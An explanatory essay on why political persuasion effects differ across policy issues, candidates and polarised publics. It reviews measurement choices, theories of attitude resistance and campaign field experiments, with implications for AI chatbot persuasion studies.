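# Why persuasion works differently on policy issues, candidates and polarised publics, and what this means for AI persuasion

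## What persuasion experiments measure, and on what targets

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think of a policy, a politician or a party. Campaigns use advertisements, phone calls and home visits. AI chatbots are another method, and can answer each person's objections as they come up. Researchers have tested all of these in experiments, and found that some opinions shift by several points after one short conversation while others barely shift.

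Persuasion effects can vary widely within a single research project. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with Americans before the 2024 elections. Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the work, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, puts the shift in preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump at two or three points on a 0–100 scale. Similar conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinion by ten points or more. The two experiments differed in subject, in design and in how the researchers calculated the change, and any explanation of the gap has to distinguish between these differences.

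### Attitudes and their targets

An *attitude* is a person's positive or negative evaluation of something, called its *target*. An *issue attitude* is an attitude towards a stated policy, such as a $15 minimum wage, and ranges from opposition to support. A *candidate evaluation* is how favourably a person rates a politician, or which of two politicians the person prefers.

*Salience* is how prominent a target is in public debate and in a person's own thinking. Researchers sometimes choose a target for its low salience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla picked universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, because they expected views on an obscure idea with some appeal in both parties to be easier to shift. A *polarised context* is one in which the parties take opposed, well-known positions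 and most voters have firmly chosen a side. In that context, a *party cue* (information about where a party or its leader stands) can give voters most of what they want to know.

The gap between issues and candidates in the Massachusetts result may reflect differences in familiarity or partisanship, rather than people being more open to argument about policies than about politicians. A presidential nominee is one of the best-known people in the country and represents a party that most voters accepted or rejected years ago, whereas an obscure ballot measure is neither well known nor tied to a party in that way. Comparing these two targets alone can't show which difference explains the gap.

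| Target | A person? | Already familiar? | Party cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential nominee in a general election | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate for a minor office in a general election | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Little-known candidate in a party primary | Yes | No | No, the rivals share a party |
| Obscure ballot measure | No | No | Usually not |
| Abortion law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Technical bill that a party leader has just endorsed | No | No | Yes |

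The useful comparisons are between rows that differ in only one column, or nearly so. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, sorted American campaigns by whether voters have a party cue, which groups primaries with ballot measures even though a primary is a contest between people. They predicted that campaign contact close to election day could persuade voters in both, but would fail in general elections. Voters' familiarity with the candidates also seems to matter. Mutz (2012), in *The Great Divide*, notes that advertising has most influence in races for low-level offices, where recognising a name may be enough to win a vote, and that there is little evidence of direct persuasion in presidential races. Lin and colleagues' own results also count against the idea that persuasion is harder simply because it concerns candidates,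 since their chatbots moved preferences between candidates by about ten points in Canada and Poland.

### Random assignment and control groups

People who discuss politics with a chatbot differ from people who don't in age, interest in politics and much else, so simply comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the conversation. Researchers therefore use a computer to assign participants at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before the conversation. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would plausibly produce, the conversation caused the difference.

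Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used this design to study support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants talked with a chatbot that argued in favour, some watched a short advocacy video, and a control group watched a placebo video, which took up time and attention but had nothing to do with politics. Support was about 20 percentage points higher among people who talked with a chatbot than in the placebo group.

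That figure is a *one-sided effect*, the difference between people who received a persuasive message and a control group that did not. In their presidential experiment, Lin and colleagues instead measured a *two-sided contrast*. They had some participants talk with a pro-Harris chatbot and the rest with a pro-Trump one, then compared the two groups. If both chatbots are equally persuasive, the contrast is twice the one-sided effect.

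If an experiment randomises individuals and finds no effect, the reason can't be that a rival campaign cancelled the effect out. As Kalla and Broockman point out, the rival campaign doesn't know who is in the treatment group, so it can't aim its reply at those people alone. Campaigns could well cancel each other out in an election as a whole. According to Mutz, the political scientist John Zaller argued that rival campaigns may each persuade a great many people, yet an observer would see no net change.

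### One conversation, several headline numbers

A *point* on a 0–100 scale is a hundredth of the distance between the two ends. Lin and colleagues, for example, asked American participants to place themselves between 0 (strongly for Harris) and 100 (strongly for Trump). A *percentage point* measures a change in the share of people who give some answer, so a rise from 48% to 60% is 12 percentage points. News reports tend to write "points" for both.

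To compare scales of different lengths, researchers often divide an effect by the *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average. Others turn a graded scale into a yes or no. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then coded any support as 1 and everything else, including neutral answers, as 0. Moving from neutral to mild support therefore changed a participant's score from 0 to 1, while moving from strong opposition to neutral left it at 0.

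A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change the results. Before a town votes on free buses, a researcher randomly assigns 300 residents to three groups of 100. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for free buses, another with one that argues against them, and the third with one that discusses gardening. Everyone then rates the proposal from 0 to 100. In the gardening group, the average rating is 50 and the standard deviation is 30. The 48 people in that group who rate the proposal above 50 count as supporters. Twelve people rate it 48, eight rate it 53, and everyone else is at least 20 points away from 50. Suppose the other two groups started with the same distribution of ratings, and each persuasive conversation shifted every person's rating by exactly six points in the intended direction.

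| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided effect | 56 − 50 | 6 points |
| Two-sided contrast | 56 − 44 | 12 points |
| One-sided effect in standard deviations | 6 ÷ 30 | 0.2 |
| Two-sided contrast in standard deviations | 12 ÷ 30 | 0.4 |
| Share saying yes, "for" chatbot against gardening | 60% − 48% | 12 percentage points |
| Share saying yes, "for" chatbot against "against" chatbot | 60% − 40% | 20 percentage points |

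Nothing about the conversation changes from row to row, and an honest headline could say 6 or 20.

The yes-or-no rows depend heavily on people's starting views. Had the twenty residents near the middle held firm views instead, the average would still have moved six points, but nobody would have changed their answer. A polarised public can therefore move on a 0–100 scale without any change in the share saying yes, while a small average shift in an undecided public can change many people's answers.

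Press coverage of the real experiments has the same problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reported a shift of almost four points among Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot and more than two among Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump one. The two-sided contrast for the whole American sample is 2.9 points. Both results are correct, but the larger figure covers only people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, while the contrast also includes people who already agreed and had little room to move further.

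Effects reported in standard deviations also need converting into points. In the experiment on universal basic income, eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against participants' views moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36. If answers were spread as widely as in the bus example, those effects would be about one point and about eleven points.

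### Room to move, time and turnout

Someone who already answers 100 on a 100-point scale can't go higher. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*, and the equivalent at the bottom of the scale a *floor effect*. Both shrink the measured effect of a message among people who agreed with it from the start. Lin and colleagues found a severe ceiling effect when they asked Americans how likely they were to vote, because the median answer before the conversation was 100%. Among Harris supporters who started below 100, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by about five points relative to the pro-Trump chatbot. Among those already at 100, the difference was about half a point.

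Ceilings also affect the comparison between the presidential race and the ballot measure. In the presidential experiment, the researchers randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot favoured, so many participants heard arguments for a choice they had already made. In the ballot measure experiment, people with strong views got either a chatbot that argued the opposite side or a neutral control conversation, so those who heard arguments had room to move. This difference in design explains some of the gap between the headline results, but most of the gap probably has another cause, because strong opponents of the measure moved by nearly 15 points relative to their control group, while voters who heard the case for the candidate they opposed moved by two to four points.

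Scales with fixed endpoints can also mislead researchers who compare the same people before and after a conversation. In Poland, participants who first put their likelihood of voting at 100% tended to give slightly lower figures afterwards. Lin and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean. A very extreme answer usually reflects, in part, the person's mood at the time, and an answer of 100% can only stay the same or fall. A control group would show the same dip, so including one lets researchers separate it from the effect of the conversation.

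*Persistence* is the share of an immediate effect that researchers can still measure weeks later. If the residents who heard the case for free buses average 56 right after the conversation and 52 a month later, while the gardening group stays at 50, the effect falls from 6 points to 2, so persistence is one third. About a third of the effect also remained after a month in the presidential experiment, according to Vargiu and Nai. To estimate persistence, Lin and colleagues measured how far each person's view had moved from the start, both right after the chat and at the follow-up survey. They then used a regression to estimate the later change as a fraction of the earlier one. About 16% of participants did not return for the follow-up. As a check, the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original view.

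A campaign can also gain votes without changing anyone's preference, by getting its own supporters to turn out. Bringing out a supporter who would have stayed at home changes the margin by one vote, whereas winning over an opponent who was going to vote anyway changes it by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Lin and colleagues asked about preference and likelihood of voting separately, and found that in their American experiment the chatbots mostly shifted preference among opponents and likelihood of voting among supporters. The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were that day, with not voting as an option. Answers to that question reflect both kinds of change, so a rise in the share choosing a candidate doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their preference.

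### The minimal-effects tradition

Researchers suspected that campaigns convert few voters long before any of these experiments. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet had the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, interviewed repeatedly from May until the presidential election, and in 1944 they published the results as *The People's Choice*. About half of the voters had made up their minds by May. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, explain that the campaign mainly gave these voters reasons to keep their choice, which the researchers called reinforcement. It moved about 14% from indecision to the choice that their religion, income and place of residence already predicted (activation), and only about 8% switched sides (conversion). Even the switchers are doubtful evidence of persuasion, since Mutz notes that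 they had seen very little political media. A 1948 study of Elmira, New York, had similar results. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, put the ratio of reinforcement to conversion at about ten to one in Erie County and nine to one in Elmira. Seymour-Ure (1996), in *Speaking Volumes*, recalled that Klapper's 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, turned "reinforcement, not change" into a slogan that students repeated in their essays. Klapper still thought that media could change minds. He argued that other influences, such as people's existing opinions, their choice of what to read and hear, and the groups they belong to, normally hold opinion in place. Where those influences are absent, he expected the media to act on people directly, and a ballot measure that few voters have ever discussed comes close to that condition.

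## Theories of why some attitudes resist persuasion

Klapper's list of stabilising influences does not explain what happens when an argument fails to move a voter. The voter may never have taken it in, may already know so much that it adds little, may think of counterarguments, or may care too deeply about the position to give it up. Each possibility has its own theory, and the theories make conflicting predictions about which voters should be hardest to persuade and on which subjects.

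### Receiving a message and accepting it

John Zaller set out the *receive-accept-sample model* in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* defines a *consideration* as any reason that might lead someone to decide a political issue one way or the other. A person has to receive a message (come across it and understand it) before accepting it as a consideration. When a pollster later asks for an opinion, the person samples from the considerations that come to mind. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most survey answers therefore reflect whatever is easiest to recall at that moment, not a settled attitude. If they are right, an opinion measured a minute after a conversation partly reflects how fresh the arguments are, and some of the effect should fade even if the person never reconsiders them.

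Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) explain in *The RAS Model* that people who follow politics closely receive more political messages, but are also better at recognising which ones clash with their values, so they reject more of those. Inattentive people might object just as much if they noticed the clash, but they often miss it.

The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. Suppose a news story criticises a state governor. This example covers only voters from the governor's own party, and its percentages are invented.

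| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the story | Chance of accepting it if received | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Moderately attentive voters change most, because they hear a fair amount and can't reject all of it. An experiment that shows everyone the story raises exposure (the first column) to 100%. The least attentive voters then become the easiest to persuade, with 70% changing their minds, and if the groups are of equal size, the average rises from about 18% to 43%. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from assigned conversations to everyday chatbot use, where people may never ask about politics.

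In this model, people can resist a message only if they know how it relates to their loyalties. When neither party has taken a position on an obscure policy, even attentive voters lack that knowledge. If all three groups accept a message equivalent to the story 70% of the time, the chances of change become 14%, 42% and 63%, so the most attentive voters are now the most likely to change their minds. Nearly everyone knows a famous candidate's party, however, and can use that knowledge to dismiss criticism or praise. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) proposed a version of the model for polarised publics, with two opposing streams of messages. If both streams are strong, opinion should split along party lines, most sharply among attentive people.

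Dobrzynska and Blais tested that prediction on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. The agreement was technical and unfamiliar, but the campaign over it was fierce. Pollsters interviewed about 80 people a day for 47 days. The model predicted reception well: 65% of the most aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. It predicted acceptance badly. Among people who had received the parties' messages, the most aware were no more likely than others to hold the view that fitted their party and values. People predisposed against the agreement turned sharply against it during the campaign, whether they were politically aware or not. People may need very little political knowledge to work out which side they are on in a heated campaign. Dobrzynska and Blais also complain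 that the model is hard to refute, because its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and a researcher can decide both after seeing the results.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defends the core model of his earlier book, but says the book neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He also takes seriously the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans readily adopt their leaders' positions on issues, but then give those positions little weight when they vote. Changing a voter's mind about a policy may therefore do nothing for the candidate who supports it.

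### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule describes how someone should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, applied it to political opinion by treating an opinion as a position on a scale plus a degree of certainty about it. Certainty enters as *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance (the standard deviation squared). The new opinion is an average of the old opinion and the message, each weighted by its precision:

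new opinion = (π × θ + w × μ) ÷ (π + w)

Here θ is the prior opinion and π is its precision, while μ is the position the message supports and w is the message's precision. The new opinion has precision π + w, so each message a person takes in gives the next one less weight.

Suppose two voters both rate a proposal at 30 out of 100, but one has barely thought about it and the other has followed it for years. Both hear an argument that points to a rating of 80 and find it equally informative.

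| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion before | 30 | 30 |
| Uncertainty about it (standard deviation) | 20 | 5 |
| Prior precision, π | 1/400 | 1/25 |
| Precision of the argument, w | 1/400 | 1/400 |
| Weight given to the argument, w ÷ (π + w) | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Opinion after | 55 | 32.9 |

The less-informed voter moves 25 points and the well-informed voter about three. Both apply the same rule to the same argument, so neither is being stubborn. The well-informed voter's prior already carries as much weight as sixteen such arguments, so one more changes little. The less-informed voter would also move less the next time, by only another eight points in response to a second, independent argument of the same quality.

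If attitudes resist persuasion because people already have a lot of information, opinions about an obscure policy should be easy to change and opinions about a famous candidate hard. Opinions about an unknown candidate should be as easy to change as those about an obscure policy, and opinions about a policy debated for decades should be as hard to change as those about a presidential nominee. In a polarised public, well-informed people should change their opinions little, but people who have taken a side without knowing much should still be open to argument.

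Bartels analysed a 1980 survey that questioned the same 758 Americans in February, June and September about Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and several issues. At face value, the answers implied that people had gained more than 80% of the information behind their September opinions since February. But survey answers contain a lot of random error, and someone who carelessly answers 60 one month and 50 the next seems to have changed their mind. After Bartels corrected for this, the share fell to a little over a third, so most of what voters thought of the two candidates was already in place before the first primary.

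Bartels estimated that the share of new information was 37% for people's overall feelings towards Carter and 41% for Reagan. For people's own views, it was 31% on government spending, 25% on defence, 32% on relations with Russia and only 7% on where they stood between liberal and conservative. The individual estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that views on familiar issues are easier to change than views of candidates. Bartels doesn't show that voters actually reason by Bayes' rule. He calls it a useful accounting device and leaves open whether it is realistic.

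Taken literally, the averaging formula also implies that the people furthest from an argument should move most. If voters have equally weak priors, an argument at 80 moves a voter at 30 by 25 points and a voter at 70 by five. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) instead finds that on dozens of policy issues, supporters and opponents shift in the same direction by about the same amount. A Bayesian model can get closer to this result by treating an argument as evidence for a claim rather than as a position on the scale. Suppose a trial result is twice as likely if a policy works as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then doubles everyone's odds that the policy works. A sceptic goes from 20% to 33% and a believer from 80% to 89%, so their shifts are much closer in size.

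### Motivated reasoning and the backfire dispute

In the Bayesian account, people judge the evidence first and then combine it with what they already think. The theory of *motivated reasoning* holds that people can't judge evidence separately from what they already think. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, argue that people want to be accurate but also want to defend their beliefs, and that they react emotionally to a political subject before they recall any facts about it. Someone who dislikes Hillary Clinton, for example, feels the dislike before recalling that she is a Democrat. The feeling then influences which arguments the person looks for and how hard they try to refute them. Taber and Lodge think people try to be fair but mostly fail.

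Taber and Lodge ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, and told everyone to be even-handed. In one task, students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, seeing only each argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association. The politically knowledgeable chose 70–75% from their own side. In another task, students rated four arguments for a policy and four against. Those with strong feelings or a lot of political knowledge rated their own side's arguments as stronger and spent several seconds longer on opposing ones. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts, most of those about opposing arguments were objections.

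The most disputed result is that some students ended up more extreme than they began. Taber and Lodge compared each student's attitude before and after the reading by fitting a line to the two scores. A slope of 1 would mean no change on average, and a slope above 1 would mean that both sides had become more extreme. The slope was 1.27 among the most knowledgeable third of the students who rated arguments about affirmative action. Students with weak initial views did not polarise.

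That is weak evidence that counter-arguments backfire. The slope comes from 44 people, and the experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading anything. The students also read both sides, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reading the opposing side.

Direct tests have mostly failed to show that corrections backfire by strengthening the false beliefs they target. In 2010, however, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. In early results from 8,100 people, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found a backfire on one topic out of 36, again the Iraqi weapons (Poynter, 2016). The fuller version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people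 and found no correction that reliably backfired.

Corrections concern facts, and a person can accept a fact without changing an attitude. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also measured attitudes. In June 2016, within weeks of the Orlando nightclub shooting, they showed a national sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study of gun laws and gun deaths. Some participants saw evidence for gun control, some saw evidence against it and some saw none. Backlash would mean, for instance, that opponents of gun control became more opposed after seeing evidence in its favour. Guess and Coppock found no backlash among supporters or opponents in this experiment or two others. They acknowledge that an average can hide a few people whose attitudes move away from the evidence. But such people would make the answers more spread out, and in the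 gun control experiment the spread was about the same whatever people had seen.

Opposing arguments therefore don't usually backfire with voters. The rest of the theory holds up better, since a reader can pick holes in an argument, give it less credit than it deserves and still move slightly towards it. Taber and Lodge accept that strong, credible evidence can persuade committed people. In this weaker form, motivated reasoning predicts ordinary persuasion on an obscure policy, because few people have feelings to defend, and stiff resistance on a famous candidate, who arouses strong feelings in almost everyone. In a polarised public, it predicts that well-informed partisans will be the hardest to persuade because they have the most counterarguments.

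### Attitude strength and moral conviction

Someone can hold an extreme position without caring much about it, as some students did in Taber and Lodge's experiments. Other students were firmly committed to moderate positions. The correlation between how extreme the students' views were and how strongly they felt about them was never above 0.20.

The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty made this distinction central to the study of *attitude strength* in a 1995 volume of that name. They define a strong attitude as one that lasts, resists attack, and influences what a person thinks and does. The claim that strong attitudes resist persuasion is then true by definition. To turn it into a testable prediction, researchers have to measure something else before presenting the argument, such as how important the issue is to the person, how certain the person feels, or how much thought they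 have given it.

Certainty is close to what Bartels calls precision, so the two theories largely agree about it. They differ over importance. Two people may be equally certain and equally well informed about a proposed speed limit, but one of them lost a child in a road accident. Krosnick and Petty's approach predicts that this person will be harder to persuade, but the averaging formula does not, unless the loss also changes how the person weighs evidence.

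The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that *moral conviction* is another source of resistance. People with a moral conviction see their view as a matter of right and wrong that applies to everyone, rather than a preference or local custom. They also tend to think that no authority or majority can make the opposite view acceptable. Skitka distinguishes moral conviction from the extremity, importance and certainty of an attitude. She argues that researchers should measure it by asking people directly, because the same issue can be moral for one person and practical for another. For example, someone who opposes the death penalty because it costs too much may change their mind after seeing new cost figures, but a person who thinks the state has no right to kill can accept those figures and stay opposed.

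On this account, resistance depends only partly on whether the target is a policy issue, a candidate or a polarised public. Most people will have weak attitudes towards an obscure policy, but even a little-known proposal can immediately touch a moral conviction, as a technical bill on embryo research might. Attitudes towards a famous candidate should be strong among committed partisans and weaker among people who chose reluctantly. A polarised public may be more persuadable than it looks, because parties can sharply divide people's answers on issues they don't care much about, and those answers should remain open to change.

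### Saturation or refusal

A researcher who sees only a small effect can't tell whether it comes from *saturation*, in which people already know too much for one more argument to matter, or *refusal to update*, in which they discount what they hear. In the numerical example, the well-informed voter moved only about three points because of a strong prior. The other voter, with the weak prior, would also move about three points if they disliked the source and gave the argument a sixteenth of the weight it deserves. The two cases have different remedies. Better information could move the voter with the weak prior if it came from a source they accepted, while the well-informed voter would need much more of it.

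Other comparisons can separate them:

| Comparison | Receive-accept-sample | Bayesian updating | Motivated reasoning | Attitude strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves least when everyone has to hear an opposing argument? | People who follow politics closely | People with the most certain views | Knowledgeable people with strong feelings | People who find the issue important or moral |
| Do facts about a little-known nominee have more effect than facts about a famous one? | Not if the party label is equally clear | Yes | Not if party loyalty drives the reaction | Yes, if people care less about the little-known one |
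| Does a much larger dose of evidence help? | Only if people fail to see that it clashes with their loyalties | Yes | Little, among committed people | Less on moral questions |

The 2020 American election allowed an approximate test of the second comparison, because voters knew far more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, ran four survey experiments with 113,742 participants in all. Statements about Biden changed opinions more than statements about Trump did. People who read criticism of Trump on a particular subject rated him lower on that subject, but their overall view of him hardly changed. They had evidently taken in the information, which saturation predicts but outright refusal does not.

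Saturation can also mean that voters have already received many messages from rival campaigns. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, Kalla noted that he and Broockman had also found minimal persuasion in quiet, uncompetitive races, so heavy advertising can't be the whole explanation. This finding is still consistent with the Bayesian account, because a voter in a quiet race may know nothing about the candidate but still knows the party, and a lifetime of opinions about a party is a strong prior. The second comparison therefore works best when researchers separately measure what voters know about the candidate and about the party.

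The amount of information people receive matters for beliefs about election fraud. Several short corrections had failed to raise Republicans' confidence in elections. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer intervention. In the four days before the 2024 election, the study randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to complete either about 24 modules on election security and fraud claims or material on the branches of government. Both groups had an AI tutor and earned rewards for learning facts, but not for changing their beliefs. Confidence in American elections was about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale in the group that studied elections, and about 15 points higher among those who initially distrusted them. An effect remained two weeks later, after Trump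 had won.

Refusal can't easily explain that. However, Stagnaro and colleagues did not vary the length of the training, so the contrast with short corrections comes from comparing different studies. Politically knowledgeable people also moved more than others, although Zaller's model and motivated reasoning both predict that they would move less when a message challenges partisan beliefs. Knowledgeable people may have learned more from the modules, since those who scored higher on the final test also showed more confidence in elections.

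All of this concerns information, so it applies best to questions of fact, such as whether election officials counted the votes properly. It explains less about a voter who regards abortion as murder, or as a woman's right, and who isn't missing a fact. To test whether moral conviction adds to resistance, a researcher would have to give the same argument to people who are equally certain and equally well informed but differ in how far they see the issue as moral. If those who see it more as a moral issue change their views less, prior information can't be the only source of resistance.

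## Campaign experiments on votes for candidates, primaries and ballot measures

Since the late 1990s, American campaigns have let political scientists test persuasion on real voters. In a *field experiment*, a campaign sends mail, phone callers or canvassers (people who knock on doors) to a random part of the list of people it wants to persuade, while the election carries on as usual. In a *survey experiment*, people who have agreed to answer questions watch an advert or read a message, then give their opinion minutes later. Field experiments are a harder test and usually less precise because, unlike in a survey experiment, people may ignore the message and any effect may fade before it is measured.

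### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman searched for every published or unpublished study that credibly measured how mail, phone calls, canvassing, television, online adverts or leaflets changed Americans' choice of candidate. They found 40 and ran nine more. They combined the existing studies in a *meta-analysis*, an average that gives precise studies more weight, and did the same for studies of ballot measures. The effects below are in percentage points of support among people the campaign reached. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages consistent with the data.

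| Setting | Average effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The best estimate is that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern at every level of government, in both close and one-sided races. Only two of the 29 underlying estimates differ significantly from zero, about as many as we would expect from chance and a mild preference for publishing positive results.

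That average of 0.13 points depends heavily on one mail experiment, published by the political scientist Alan Gerber in 2004, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Weighting each estimate by its precision reproduces the average and gives this experiment about 70% of the weight. Without it, the average rises to about 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. The effect is still small, but the evidence for zero effect is weaker than the original average suggests.

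Face-to-face contact should have the best chance of persuading voters, since it raises turnout more than mail or phone calls do. Older studies measured its persuasive effect imprecisely because most people don't open the door. Kalla and Broockman, in *Online Appendix for The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact*, describe a 2008 experiment in Wisconsin in which people on the canvassing list were 1.9 points less supportive of the canvassers' candidate than the control group. Canvassers reached only about a fifth of the list, so the estimated effect of a conversation is about five times as large, at −9.4 points, and so is the uncertainty, with an interval from about −20 to +1. The eight existing studies of personal contact close to election day found an average effect of −2 points, with a margin of error of more than three points.

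Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labour federation, ran and paid for the nine new studies. It pays canvassers to talk to voters, typically in support of Democrats. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman advised it without pay and analysed the data. In the randomised experiments, Working America's polling division first invited voters by letter to take a paid online survey on many subjects, without mentioning the canvass. Canvassers then visited the people who had answered. At a random half of the homes they made a political pitch, and at the other half they usually asked where people got their news. Days later, the polling division surveyed everyone who had come to the door in either group. Comparing only people who opened the door avoids the dilution that spoiled the Wisconsin estimate.

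In brief conversations, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then argued from the candidates' records on that issue. Among the randomised experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction to the one intended. Kalla and Broockman combined the new studies with older ones on personal contact and found an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. They conclude that the best estimate of the effect in general elections is zero. The upper end of that interval would still mean one extra supporter for every 60 conversations, which could decide a very close race.

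Most of these estimates come from surveys rather than ballot counts. Most of the older studies asked people how they would vote or had voted. In the new ones, Kalla and Broockman combined questions about vote choice and candidate favourability into an index and measured the effect in standard deviations. They halved it to approximate percentage points, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote in an evenly split race is 50 points, so 0.02 standard deviations is one point. Some older experiments randomised whole precincts, the small districts in which Americans vote, and used the official returns. Their average effect was −0.02 points, so misreporting in surveys probably doesn't explain the lack of persuasion.

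### Early effects and late exceptions

Kalla and Broockman found exceptions to the zero in two circumstances. One is contact months before a general election, when researchers measure the effect immediately. In four studies they could follow what happened next, and in three of those the campaign also repeated its efforts closer to the election:

| Race and method | Early contact, measured at once | Same early contact, measured later | Repeated near the election |
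|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio seat in the US Senate, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

All the effects in the first column of results are statistically significant, and none of the others are. The television adverts for Governor Rick Perry of Texas lost their effect within a week. Kalla and Broockman argue that early contact makes some consideration more salient while voters are hearing little else. In their account, news coverage has made every side's points familiar by the autumn, so the early message's effect has faded and a new message adds nothing.

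The decay is less certain than it looks in the table. The later estimates have margins of error of roughly three to seven points, so part of the early effect could have survived in any one study. An unusually large result also tends to shrink when researchers measure it again, even if nobody has changed their mind back. And early contact doesn't reliably work. Working America's first Ohio canvass, in early June 2016, moved support in the Senate race by only about half a point, while the late August canvass produced the 5.9-point effect.

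The other exception is three studies that found persuasion close to election day. In each, the campaign had made an unusual effort to identify persuadable voters and was attacking a candidate with an unusual weakness.

The clearest case comes from Oregon's 2008 Senate election, where the political scientists Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group surveyed voters, then sent mail only to those who shared its view. Many of them didn't realise that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The mail corrected that belief and raised support for the group's preferred candidate by about 3.9 points. Few campaigns could copy this, because it requires a senator who disagrees with his own supporters on an issue, and most voters never answer the survey needed to identify whom to mail.

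In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left leaflets attacking the Republican governor over a law that barred transgender people from using the bathrooms that matched their gender identity. The leaflets seemed to move Black voters towards the governor's opponent but white voters away from the opponent, so Working America dropped many white voters from its list. In Ohio, it used its August experiment to choose whom to visit in the final weeks, and support for Hillary Clinton, its presidential candidate, rose by an estimated 2.75 points among the voters it reached. The canvassers may have been telling voters something new, because they talked about the economy while more than 60% of Clinton's television adverts dealt only with the candidates' personal characteristics.

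Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, report that targeting of this kind gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. The underlying estimates are uncertain. The Ohio interval runs from 0.3 to 5.2 points, and the final-weeks studies compared changes in opinion between people canvassers reached and people they didn't, without assigning visits at random. That comparison is valid only if both groups' opinions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three exceptions could be flukes.

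### Primaries and ballot measures

In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, Working America supported Jim Kenney. Its canvassers reached 419 people in early April, six weeks before the vote. They asked half of these people about the city's most urgent problem and which candidate they preferred, then made the case for Kenney on that problem. A week later, support for Kenney was about 11 points higher in this group than in the placebo half, a much larger effect than any of the 2016 general-election canvasses had.

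The 11-point estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 3 to 20 points, because only 194 people answered the survey a week later. Of the 211 people who had heard the pitch, 110 answered, compared with 84 of the 208 in the placebo group. If the pitch made Kenney's new supporters more willing to respond, the estimate is too high, although Kalla and Broockman found that the two sets of respondents had started with similar views of him. In the last week of the campaign, 155 people answered another survey. The gap was then 9 points, with an interval from about −5 to 23, so the effect may have lasted almost in full or disappeared.

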